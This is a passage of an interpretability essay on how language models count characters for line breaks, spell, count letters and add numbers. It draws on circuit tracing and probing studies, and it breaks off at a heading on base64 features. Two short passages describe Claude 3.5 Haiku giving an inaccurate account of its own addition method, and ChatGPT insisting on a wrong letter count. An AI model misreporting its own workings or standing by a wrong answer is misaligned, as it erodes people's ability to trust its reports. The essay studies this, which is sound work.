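Named features are consistent with the strong claim but can't establish it. Describable features refute the claim if a human concept must already have a word. If a human concept is anything people can readily grasp, most describable features are compatible with the claim. For example, anyone who has used a dictionary can think about words beginning with R. But adjusting the length of a vector to flatten a set of probabilities is much further from ordinary thought, even though a paragraph is enough to explain it.

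The undescribed features may be the most serious evidence against the strong claim. They are few, but they matter because they are active so often. If 21 letter features make up 20% of the dense ones in layer 25, there are about 105 dense features among 16,384 entries, or 0.6%. But each is active on more than a tenth of tokens, so an average token activates more than ten of them. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each feature by its frequency when scoring how interpretable a dictionary is, because a simple average can be high even when the most active features are unexplained. In their own dictionaries, more frequent features tended to be harder to interpret.

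A feature that no one has described may be an artefact of the autoencoder, a mixture of several ordinary features, or a concept unfamiliar to people. An artefact should usually disappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start, and deleting it should have little effect on the model's output. A mixture should split into recognisable features when researchers use a different method. An unfamiliar concept should keep appearing, affect the model's behaviour, and remain hard for people to describe.

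The survey can't separate these cases. Sun and colleagues' retraining control is evidence against dismissing dense features as a whole as artefacts, but it is weak evidence about any one of them. Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer features. Different autoencoders divide the same space differently, which fits that suspicion but would also fit a set of unfamiliar concepts that each autoencoder had split differently. Smith and colleagues doubt that a model necessarily contains a definite set of "true concepts" for a dictionary to recover. If it doesn't, some undescribed features may have no better description to find.

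## How a model counts characters and finds the end of a line

Researchers can know that a feature follows position without knowing what the model uses it for. To find out, they have to trace one task from the input to the predicted token. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues did this for line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025).

Emails, source code and court rulings often limit each line to a fixed number of characters. A person writing can see when a line is nearly full, but a model receives only numbers that identify the tokens. It has to learn in training how long each token is and how to find the margin.

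### A word that doesn't fit

In the study's main example, no line may be longer than 50 characters. The last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which takes up 42 characters and leaves 8. The next word is "aluminum", which needs 10 characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it. The model therefore has to predict a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

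To get both cases right, the model needs the number of characters already in the line, the maximum number allowed, and the length of the next word. The limit does not appear in the text. The two lines above have 49 and 47 characters, and adding "the" would have brought the 49-character line to 53. From these lines alone, the limit could be anything from 49 to 52, and at 52 "aluminum." would just fit, so even an ideal predictor would give the line break a probability slightly below 1. Haiku gave it 0.79.

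To find the features involved, Gurnee and colleagues used a dictionary of 10 million features, which they trained much like a sparse autoencoder but on several layers at once. They drew a graph of how the features active in this example affected one another. They also rewrapped ordinary prose to 28 different line widths, from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku usually predicted the new line breaks correctly by the third line.

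### Adding up token lengths

To count characters, the model first needs the length of each token, which the token's initial vector already contains. When the researchers averaged the initial vectors of all one-character tokens, all two-character tokens and so on up to 14, the averages formed a roughly circular pattern.

Attention heads in the first layer turn these lengths into a character count for the line. Each head makes only a rough estimate, based mainly on the number of tokens since the last line break. For about the first four tokens of a line, one of these heads attends to the line break. Tokens average about four characters, so during this stretch its output corresponds to about 4 × 4 = 16 characters. Further along, it spreads its attention over the most recent tokens, up to about eight. Once it no longer attends to the line break, the line must have at least 4 + 8 = 12 tokens,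 and its output corresponds to about 12 × 4 = 48 characters. The head raises its estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer than average and lowers it if they are shorter.

Different heads switch at different points in the line, so their sum is much more accurate than any single head. Five heads in the first layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.93. Eleven heads from the first two layers reached 0.97, because those in the second layer refine the first layer's estimate. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention heads affected the count about four times as much as a layer's other main components, which process each token separately.

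### One count, ten features

A linear regression on the residual stream after the first two layers recovers the count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985. However, the dictionary has ten features for the count, each active over a limited range, which suggests that the model doesn't store the count as a single number that grows along one direction. At the word "called", for example, one active feature covers roughly 35 to 55 characters and another covers 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count rises, much as people's sense of number becomes coarser for larger numbers. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons in an animal's brain that each respond to one part of its surroundings.

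The researchers then averaged the model's vectors for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which followed a smooth, twisting curve within those dimensions. This is a feature manifold, a curve or surface along which a quantity varies smoothly. The ten features mark points along the curve. Two or three are active at a time, and their relative strengths indicate a position between them.

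In a survey of features, these ten would look like separate concepts, though they represent a single quantity. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a sparse autoencoder can represent a curve in two ways. The autoencoder can divide the curve into short stretches with a feature for each, as happened here, or use a small group of features that together span the whole curve.

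Dictionaries of different sizes gave the count features very similar ranges, so the ranges don't seem to be an accident of one dictionary. But some features split. Three of them covered about 20 to 45 characters. One was active whatever the line width, another was more active on wide lines, and the third was most active when the line was almost full.

### Why a curve works better than a number line

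The simplest way to store a number would be as a length along a single direction, but to keep neighbouring counts a fixed distance apart, the vector for 150 would have to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. A transformer also repeatedly rescales its vectors to a standard length, which would squeeze the large counts together. If the counts lie along a curve instead, their vectors can all have about the same length and differ in direction.

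Plain numbers are also a disadvantage when the model compares the count with the width of the line. An attention head compares two vectors by taking their dot product, which for two plain numbers is just their product. A count of 42 and a width of 50 give 2,100, with 8 characters left. A count of 100 and a width of 140 give 14,000, with 40 left. The product grows with the length of the line and doesn't indicate when the end is near.

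Now suppose that both quantities lie on a circle, with each character worth 2.4 degrees, so that 150 characters make a full turn. The dot product of two points on a circle of radius 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. If a head first rotates the count i forward by s characters, its comparison with the width k is

score = cos(2.4° × (i + s − k))

The score is highest when k − i = s, that is, when exactly s characters remain. The same head therefore works for any line width. With s = 8, the score reaches its maximum of 1 at a count of 42 on a 50-character line and at 112 on a 120-character line.

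A single circle separates nearby counts poorly, because two counts that are 5 apart still have a similarity of 0.98. Extra dimensions help separate them. The next table compares one circle with an average over three circles, where the second turns twice as fast as the first and the third turns three times as fast. Three circles need six dimensions, the same number as in Haiku.

| Difference between two counts | Similarity with one circle | Similarity with three circles |
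|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.31 | −0.44 |
| 50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |

With three circles, the similarity falls faster but rises again at 50. Gurnee and colleagues found faint bands of this kind in Haiku and call them ringing. The three circles simplify Haiku's curve, which also stretches out at higher counts. But waves like these came within 10% of the best possible choice of dimensions at capturing the variation among Haiku's count vectors.

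### Comparing the count with the width

Haiku stores the width of each line on the token for the line break at its end. Attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads compare this width with the current character count. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and for the same width have a similarity of only about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues found that after a boundary head transforms these directions, the similarity is close to 1, but each count now best matches a slightly larger width. This is the rotation in the formula above. The head attends most strongly to the line break when the current line is a few characters short of the limit.

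One boundary head is not enough to measure how many characters remain, because its output is nearly the same for 5 remaining characters as for 17. Haiku uses several, each with a different shift. In one set of three, the first head's output changes most between 0 and 10 remaining characters and again between 15 and 20, the second's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. Their sum changes steadily over the whole range. After finding the first head, the researchers predicted that there must be more, because a single head could not produce a curve with enough bends.

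In the last step, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. At about 90% of the network's depth, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next token vary along directions nearly at right angles to each other. On a graph with these two quantities as axes, a diagonal line separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. In the example, 8 characters remain and the word needs 10, so the case falls on the line-break side. The corresponding boundary in the model's own space is a plane, which scored an AUC of 0.91 when the researchers applied it to real text. Given one place where a line break comes next and one where it doesn't, the plane ranks the first as the likelier break 91% of the time. Some of the error arises because Haiku sometimes predicts the wrong word.

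Some features respond only when the likely next word is too long for the line, and they make a line break more probable. Several also make long tokens in general less probable, which is useful because if the line doesn't end, whatever comes next must be short. Other features concern lines that ended early. If a line stopped with 12 characters to spare, the first word of the next line probably needed more room than that. Gurnee and colleagues note that anyone skimming example passages would probably have dismissed these as general features for line breaks.

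### Interventions and illusions

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by deleting the dimensions of Haiku's internal state that hold the character count. Haiku's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break, but changed little elsewhere. Deleting the dimensions for the number of characters remaining in the line had the same effect.

They then replaced the count in the aluminum example by subtracting the average vector for the true count from the vectors for the last two words and adding the average for a different count. This changed whether Haiku predicted a line break, even when they altered only the six dimensions of the curve. Since the text stayed the same, the different prediction must have come from the count or from something else stored in those dimensions. Together with the selective damage from the deletions, this is strong evidence that Haiku uses the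 count to place line breaks.

The researchers found that in listings of changes to computer code, some of the counting heads that usually attend to the previous line break attend instead to the characters "@@", which mark a place where it makes sense to restart the count. They then inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line. These heads attended to both the marker and the line break, and Haiku no longer predicted a break.

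The researchers tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. The few that badly disrupted this prediction were mostly pairs that occur in code, such as "}}" and "||", and these also tended to draw attention away from the line break. "@@" also misled the model when it had to choose the shorter of two pieces of text. Its choice depended on how much text came after the "@@", as if the count had restarted there.

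Gurnee and colleagues call these visual illusions, by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter. They also show that what the model counts is closer to "characters since the last place where counting usually starts" than to "characters since the last line break". In code, that place may be a marker in the middle of a line.

### What the researchers looked for first

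Gurnee and colleagues began with probes and patching, before looking at the dictionary, and made little progress. They knew the task and that Haiku could do it, but their probes targeted quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a combination of the current position and the line width. They had not thought to separate the width from the count, and they did not expect to find the width only on line-break tokens. They also began by probing for a single number along a single direction.

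The researchers found dozens of features in the dictionary that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but they could not tell them apart by reading passages. The differences became clear only when they tested the features on artificial text, where they controlled the line width and knew every character count.

A failed probe, like a failed search for a feature, is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks something.

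### The same count in other models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they can look for the same structure in models with published weights. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and checked how often each model's top prediction was a line break where one was due. They also fitted a linear probe for the character count at every layer.

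| Model | Line breaks predicted | R² of the best linear probe | Layer of that probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 0.36 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% for the Gemma-3 family | 0.49 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 |

Size alone doesn't explain which models succeed. The largest GPT-2 model got 20% of the line breaks right, while the much smaller Pythia-410m got 64%. Sinii and Balagansky suspect the training data explain the difference, which is plausible but untested.

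The probe scores also don't track success well. The two Pythia models have almost the same score, yet the larger one predicts line breaks far more often. A model can represent the count accurately and still fail to compare it with the line width or the length of the next word. Gemma-3-4B has a low probe score although the Gemma family does well, perhaps because it stores the count in a form that a linear probe can't easily recover.

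In all the models except GPT-2, the average vectors for each count followed a smooth curve, and in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 individual features peaked at positions spread over almost the whole line. Automatic labels for these features often missed their role in counting. In the open models, unlike in Haiku, the count was never clearest in the first two layers. Three dimensions captured 94% to 98% of the variation in the open models, while six were needed to reach 95% in Haiku. This difference in dimensions may come partly from the test, since Gurnee and colleagues mixed 28 line widths, while Sinii and Balagansky used only one. In three of the open models, the curve made one full turn about every 155 positions, close to the length of the test lines.

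In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring, in three dimensions of the fifth layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Deleting these dimensions greatly increased the model's errors at every line width they tested, while deleting three random dimensions had hardly any effect. This confirms in a second model that the count matters for line breaks.

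They then trained the model to make its helix more regular, without rewarding it for correct line breaks. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced the error to 4.6, but left the helix much less regular. Copying only the improved helix into the original model barely reduced the error, from 13.5 to 12.9, which weakens the case for the helix as the explanation. So training that targets the helix must also change other parts of the model that matter for line breaks, and a cleaner count is not the main thing the original model lacks.

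### Counting down to other endings

Models have to anticipate many kinds of endings, including line breaks. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences with a given number of words and a given last word, such as ten words ending in "telescope". For sentences of up to ten words, the model almost always wrote exactly the requested number.

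To find where the model stored the target length, the researchers replaced its internal state at the length instruction with the state from a prompt that asked for a shorter sentence. When they did this in the right layers, the model was ready to end the sentence early. Three attention heads in layer 18 read the target from that position, and their combined output grew steadily until just before the last word.

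The same heads work when the text doesn't give a length. If a text contains two random strings of 20 characters, the model predicts that a third will also have about 20. It stores the length on the token that closes each string. When the researchers replaced the states at those tokens with ones from a text with shorter strings, the model predicted a shorter third string. The heads compare the current position with the target using two curves that line up where position equals length, as in Haiku.

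Targets in words and targets in characters also had similar vectors, apart from a fixed conversion rate. The heads therefore seem to use something like "nearly finished", whatever the unit. Dunefsky and colleagues searched ordinary text for places where the heads' output resembled their output at the end of a sentence. They found the ends of hashes, cells in text tables and tweets quoted in news articles, as well as the lines of a haiku. They picked these examples by hand and did not intervene on them, so the examples illustrate possible uses but don't show how often the heads matter there.

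A model may estimate how much it has left to write even when no length is fixed. *How Much is Left?* (2026) reports that a linear probe on Qwen3-32B estimated the remaining length of its answers to school mathematics problems with an average error 62% smaller than a constant guess would give. This is evidence that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it.

Models do not seem to use one scale for everything that comes in order. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) looked for a general direction for order in a large language model and did not find one. Each of the three kinds of ordered concept it tested had its own set of dimensions.

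### Brackets, indentation and tables

A model must also track other kinds of position in code and tables. A closing bracket needs an earlier opening bracket that is still unclosed, indentation determines which block a line of Python belongs to, and a table cell should fit its column. In Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found features for particular table rows and columns, with curves much like the one for character counts.

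In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for such curves in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. They trained probes on four of these quantities and measured how many dimensions accounted for 90% of the variation among the average vectors.

| Quantity | Accuracy of the best probe | Dimensions for 90% of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Column of a table | 98–100% | 1 |
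| Level of indentation | 94–95% | 2–3 in Gemma 2, 1 in the middle layers of Qwen3 |
| Row of a table | 75–82% | 3–4 in Gemma 2, 1 in the middle layers of Qwen3 |
| Depth of brackets | 53–57% | 1 |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that a simple curve forms when a model can read the quantity from the current token, and that quantities which depend on many earlier tokens take more dimensions. Bracket depth depends on earlier tokens, because an opening bracket looks the same at every depth, but it is a poor example of this pattern. The probe was at least 99% accurate on its training examples and only slightly more than 50% accurate on new ones, which suggests that it had mostly learned which tokens went with which depths in the training set. In the Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, the average vectors for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, while depth 0 stood apart. A single dimension could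 then account for most of the variation by marking only whether any bracket is open, which is useful for predicting code but doesn't count the depth.

The results for indentation and tables are more convincing, because the probes worked on new examples. Replacing the values of the three most important dimensions with those from a token at another level made the probes much less accurate, while replacing three random dimensions did not. But the researchers measured only the probes' accuracy, so they did not show that the models use these dimensions to make predictions.

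The earlier paper *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately seven older models closed brackets in short lines of Python. All seven were always right when a line needed one or two closing brackets. Most did badly on three or four, and the GPT-2 models never got four right.

The researchers then scored every attention head and many neurons by how accurately each would have chosen the answer on its own. Most of the accurate ones were accurate for only one number of brackets. One head in CodeLlama-7b, however, was right almost every time for all four numbers, beating the whole model's average of 96%. When Rai and colleagues strengthened the most reliable components, some models' accuracy rose from 0% to around 100%. These models already had components that could find the answer, but less reliable ones outweighed them. This is quite unlike the orderly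 sequence of steps in Haiku, though these models were smaller and did the task badly.

A model's ability to track position also depends heavily on the order of the tokens, as tests with tables show. Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, gave three models tables of 256 cells and asked them to find a row by its value in one column and report its value in another. They wrote each table either row by row or column by column. For tables with 64 rows and 4 columns, accuracy was 42 to 54 percentage points higher with row-by-row order. For tables with 4 rows and 64 columns, it was 35 to 59 points higher with column-by-column order.

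When models made mistakes on tables written row by row, they tended to find the right row but the wrong column, and with tables written column by column they did the reverse. A person can follow a printed grid easily in either direction. For a model, cells that are neighbours on the page may be hundreds of tokens apart, so "same row" and "same column" are not equally easy to follow, even though both have everyday names.

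### How the curve forms

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines of a fixed width. The curve for the count appeared fairly abruptly, just as the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Deleting the dimensions that would later hold the count had no effect early in training, but did more and more damage as the curve took shape. This fits the idea that the model learns the count because it helps with prediction, though a small model trained on artificial text may learn differently from one that has to predict everything else as well.

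The curve's rippled shape has two compatible explanations. Gurnee and colleagues explain it as a good use of limited space. They simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repelled all the others, and the points settled into a rippled curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) instead derives similar curves from how often words occur together in text, and finds them in simple word vectors trained on Wikipedia, where the months form a circle in calendar order.

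### Is "characters left on the line" a human concept?

People can describe this quantity in five words, and typists once relied on a bell that rang when only a few characters were left in the line. Like most features people can describe, it is compatible with the strong claim unless a concept must already have its own word to count as human.

The curve doesn't make the model's concept of a character count alien. Language models also represent months on a loop, and that doesn't make their concept of May alien. Gurnee and colleagues point out that models represent colours and years on curves too. Scott Alexander expected this kind of low-level strangeness in how a network stores a quantity.

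The features that combine several quantities are better evidence that training on human language doesn't force models to adopt human concepts. "Between 20 and 45 characters into a line that is almost full" is easy enough to understand, but it is hard to think of anyone who has needed the idea. The same is true of a count that restarts at "@@". These features can still be described, but each takes a longer description than the last, and a reader who knew only the label "character count" would make wrong predictions about the model.

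People could describe these quantities once they found them, but they had not guessed them in advance, even though they understood the task completely.

Line breaks may also be an unusually favourable case. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying tasks that a model does well and for which researchers can easily generate and check examples. People must already be able to say what the right answer is to check these examples, so studies of such tasks will tend to find quantities that people can describe, whatever else the model contains.

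## How models spell words and add numbers

In school, children learn letters first and then build words from them. They learn to add by lining up the digits, starting on the right and carrying. Researchers can compare these methods with what happens inside a model.

### Learning letters from tokens

According to *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025), a model typically receives "strawberry" as the tokens "st", "raw" and "berry". The number that identifies "berry" doesn't show that it contains two r's. *CUTE* (2024), a set of tests on spelling and editing words, points out that models can infer the letters only from context.

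Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, investigated where models get clues about a token's spelling. They trained a probe to decide from a token's initial vector whether the token contains a particular letter. Half of the tokens contained the letter and the other half, matched in length, did not, so guessing would score 50%. The probe scored 84% on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and 67% on a small model they had trained on web text. They then retrained the small model on altered text or with altered tokenizers.

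English spelling is one source of clues. For example, "ck" rarely begins a word and tends to follow a short vowel, so the tokens before a piece of a word carry information about its letters. To isolate this effect, the researchers cut every word into groups of three letters, so "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". The probe scored 80% on later pieces of a word but only 50% on first pieces.

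The tokenizer is another source of information about spelling. If it merges "b" with "c" before "c" with "d", then "abcd" may come out as "a" and "bcd". With the opposite priority, it may come out as "ab" and "cd". The letters inside tokens therefore affect which tokens appear side by side. Sato and Sasano replaced every letter in the training text at random, which left no words, and used a tokenizer with merge rules they had designed. The probe still scored 62%. When they also replaced the tokens at random, the score fell to 50%.

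Meaning and grammar help models spell a little. "Slip", "slide" and "slope" have related meanings and share their first two letters, and many past-tense verbs end in "-ed". In models that took whole words as tokens, removing either the meaning clues or the grammar clues lowered the score by three or four points, from 61%. The researchers could not rule out a more direct source, such as word lists or spelling rules in the web text.

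Letters are a human concept, but a model can learn about them partly from how its tokenizer splits text into pieces, which human readers never see.

### Where spelling appears in the network

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, gave four models a few examples such as "hello : h e l l o" and asked them to spell other single tokens. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94% of them perfectly and Amber-6.7B 59%. The researchers then trained probes to identify each letter from a token's initial vector. In three of the models, the probes identified the first letter more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy fell with each later letter. The models spelled the later letters much more accurately than the probes identified them, so most of the information about those letters must come from later layers.

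Probes on the state just before each letter improved sharply slightly before the halfway point of LLaMA3-8B and were almost perfect near the end. High accuracy near the end is expected, because a model that is about to write "k" has to represent "k" as its next token. The probes therefore show when the model has worked out a letter, but they give little evidence about where it stored the spelling.

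A person who can spell "language" can also find its fifth letter by counting. Hiraoka and Inui note that models that spell whole tokens well often fail to name the letter at a given position. Their ability to spell seems to depend on producing the letters in order.

### Counting the r's in "strawberry"

People began asking chatbots how many r's are in "strawberry" around mid-2024, according to Cambridge Mathematics' *Can AI really do maths or is it just guessing cleverly*. Many chatbots answered two. In August 2025, models still averaged only 50.3% on *CharBench* (2025), a test of counting letters and finding their positions.

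Tokenization, the usual explanation for why models miscount letters, can't be the whole explanation. *State Stream Transformer* describes a model that correctly wrote out "S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y" and then counted two r's, even though the letters were already separated in its own text.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked for the fault inside models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They asked 10,000 counting questions, with the answers split equally among one, two and three, and the models had to answer without writing out their working. Most scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Before training to follow instructions, the Gemma and Qwen models nearly always answered "1", while the LLaMA models spread their answers almost evenly. Yet probes on the last token of the word recovered the right count more than 80% of the time, even when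 the model answered wrongly.

Datta and colleagues conclude that the models compute the right answer and that the last layers then suppress it. In one Qwen model, for example, the final layer raised the probability of "1", the model's habitual answer, by about 30 percentage points. Rai and colleagues found something similar with brackets, where unreliable components outweighed reliable ones.

The evidence for suppression is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The researchers trained a separate probe for each letter, so the probes didn't have to work out from the question which letter to count, as the model does. A probe may also do some of the adding if the vector only records which letters each piece contains. The measurements of the last layers came only from questions that the models got wrong, where some layer had to favour the wrong answer. The results do show that the models had much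 of the information they needed and failed to use it.

Current models do much better, though unevenly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the leading models answered the "strawberry" question correctly, but could still get it wrong when the word was misspelled with an extra r. It also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on this question. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple how many rs* reports that after ChatGPT passed the test, users found that it still made mistakes with "cranberry". Landymore (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that in September 2026 ChatGPT's voice mode spelled out "seventeen" correctly but insisted that it had three e's rather than four. An OpenAI employee said that voice mode was running on an older model than GPT-6.

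Models can also count much further than three. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested how many repeated characters a model can count exactly. Claude Fable 5 counted up to 317, with a few isolated errors. Another leading model counted up to 89 a's when they were separated by commas, but only 19 when they were separated by section signs (§). The choice of separator would hardly matter to a person counting on paper. Both models count correctly over some range, so they have something like the concept of a count, but at least one model's use of that concept depends heavily on how the items are written.

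### Two paths to 95

Tokenization can obscure the digits of a number, just as it can obscure the letters of a word. Many models receive "36" as a single token, so they don't get a separate 3 and 6 to line up in columns.

Anthropic researchers first traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in *Circuit Tracing*, and they examined the same sum further in a companion study. To find out what each feature responded to, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found two paths that run in parallel:

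- **Rough size.** A feature for adding something near 57 contributes to one for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". That feature activates another for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit.** A feature for a second number ending in 9 contributes to one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". That feature activates another for a sum ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the next closest, 85, is 7 away. The rough path can therefore be wrong by up to 4 and still lead to the right answer. In the school method, 6 + 9 = 15 leaves a 5 in the last column and a 1 to carry into the tens. Haiku also seems to have memorised that 6 and 9 give a 5, as people do, but nothing in the traced paths corresponds to the carried 1. Haiku instead gets the tens digit from its rough estimate of the sum.

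The researchers traced these paths through a replacement model, which swaps some of Haiku's components for more interpretable imitations. Because the imitations could miss a step, the researchers also intervened on Haiku itself, using a different kind of text, academic citations. The feature for "6 plus 9" is active in citations where the journal's volume number ends in 6 and the year before its first volume ends in 9. For volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku predicts the year 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

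That is good evidence that the feature represents a fact about addition, since the citation contains no plus sign and doesn't mention 1959. The feature also helps with tables of astronomical measurements, where a period that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three other models represent the numbers themselves. They propose that the vector h for a number a is approximately

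h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first entry grows steadily with the number. Each pair of cosine and sine places the number on a circle, with the position repeating every T steps. The matrix C converts these nine entries into the model's much longer vector. A line combined with one circle forms a helix. This shape has four circles, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call it a generalised helix.

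On a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles. Beckmann and Queloz describe the same trick in a small transformer trained on sums that start again from zero after a fixed number. For 36 + 59, the four circles give:

| Circle repeats every | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, less full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
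| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It ends in 95 |

The steadily growing entry distinguishes 95 from 195.

In GPT-J, attention heads copy the representations of both numbers to the last token of the problem. Layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert this into an answer. To test the first part of this account, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a problem, then replaced GPT-J's state at that number with the helix for the original one. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they copied in the entire original state. Deleting the helix did about as much damage as deleting the whole state, while a helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect.

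The nine entries therefore hold most of what GPT-J uses to add. They worked less well for multiplication and for division into whole numbers, which suggests that the model also represents numbers in other ways. The weakest part of the account is the central step. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model combines the angles through identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

but they could not isolate this calculation inside the model.

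### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had argued a few months earlier, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, that models add without any single procedure. They examined individual neurons in four models, including GPT-J. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to produce most correct answers. Many of these neurons follow a narrow rule. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes numbers in that range more likely. For 226 − 68, this neuron and many others each make 158 slightly more likely, and together they make it the most likely answer.

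The researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons into these types. Accuracy was 95% before they switched off any neurons. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit that type's rule, and by less on other problems. The mechanism formed gradually during the training of Pythia-6.9B, with no sign that it had replaced an earlier one.

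The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be using the circle that repeats every two steps, and one that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be using the steadily growing entry. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons repeat with the same periods as the helix. If the neurons' rules depend on a helix, switching off one type of neuron would cause the same selective damage that Nikankin and colleagues measured.

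Researchers still disagree about whether the model first represents the sum as a whole or whether many small rules contribute directly to the answer. At some layers, a helix for the sum captured the useful content of GPT-J's state better than a general-purpose summary with three times as many dimensions. This supports the first account, at least for GPT-J. The evidence was weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the method they describe may be one of several that models use together. Haiku's two paths fit either account. The last-digit path does the job of the circle that repeats every ten steps, while the features for approximate sums resemble the small rules.

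### Sharing a concept without sharing the method

When the Anthropic researchers asked Haiku how it had reached 95, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the sum again in that conversation and found the same features and the same two paths as before. They think Haiku separately learned to add and to explain addition. Its answer imitates explanations in its training text, which describe how people are taught to add.

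One reply is that people can't report how they do mental arithmetic either, which is largely true of single-digit sums. Most adults can't say how they know that 6 + 9 is 15, except that it comes to mind. For 36 + 59, someone who rounded 59 up to 60 and then took 1 away can usually say so, although people too may sometimes give the textbook method from habit. No one has traced this sum through a human brain in comparable detail, and the brain may well make a rough estimate alongside the carrying.

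Haiku's wrong description of how it adds doesn't show that it lacks the concept of a sum, since by that standard many people would lack the concept too. But this comparison with people gives no reason to trust a model's account of its own method, which matters for other attempts to learn about models by asking them.

People who add with an abacus and people who add with a pencil use different methods but share the concept of a sum, and on this evidence Haiku shares it too. The features for last digits are more specifically human, because numbers have last digits only when written in a particular base, and circles that repeat every ten steps reflect people's choice of base ten. A model trained on text with numbers written in base twelve would presumably learn different circles.

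These results support the weak claim for "sum" and "last digit", even though nobody taught the models to add like this. They do little to refute the strong claim, because most of the parts are easy to describe. The exceptions are the 9% of important neurons in Llama3-8B that fitted none of the types. Nikankin and colleagues inspected some by hand and found no clearly identifiable pattern. They also warn that they chose the types by looking for patterns that people can recognise, so even a neuron that fitted one may also do something else.

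## Features for code, markup, base64 and other text that is not prose

Much of the "human text" in a training set isn't prose. It includes source code, computer logs, error messages, and web markup, the tags that identify headings and links for a browser. It also includes genetic sequences, written as long runs of A, T, C and G, and images and other files encoded as strings of seemingly random characters. A model has to predict all of this, even though machines produced a good deal of it and hardly anyone reads the encoded files.

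### How base64 works

Base64 is a way of writing any file with 64 ordinary characters: the capital and small letters, the ten digits, "+" and "/". Computers store files as bytes, which are groups of eight binary digits. Base64 takes three bytes at a time, regroups their 24 digits into four sixes, and writes one character for each six. A space is the byte 00100000, so three spaces give

00100000 00100000 00100000 → 001000 000010 000000 100000

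In decimal, the four groups are 8, 2, 0 and 32. Base64 numbers its capital letters from A at 0 and its lowercase letters from a at 26, so three spaces are encoded as "ICAg". Anyone could work this out by hand, but few people would recognise the string as three spaces.

### Three features for base64

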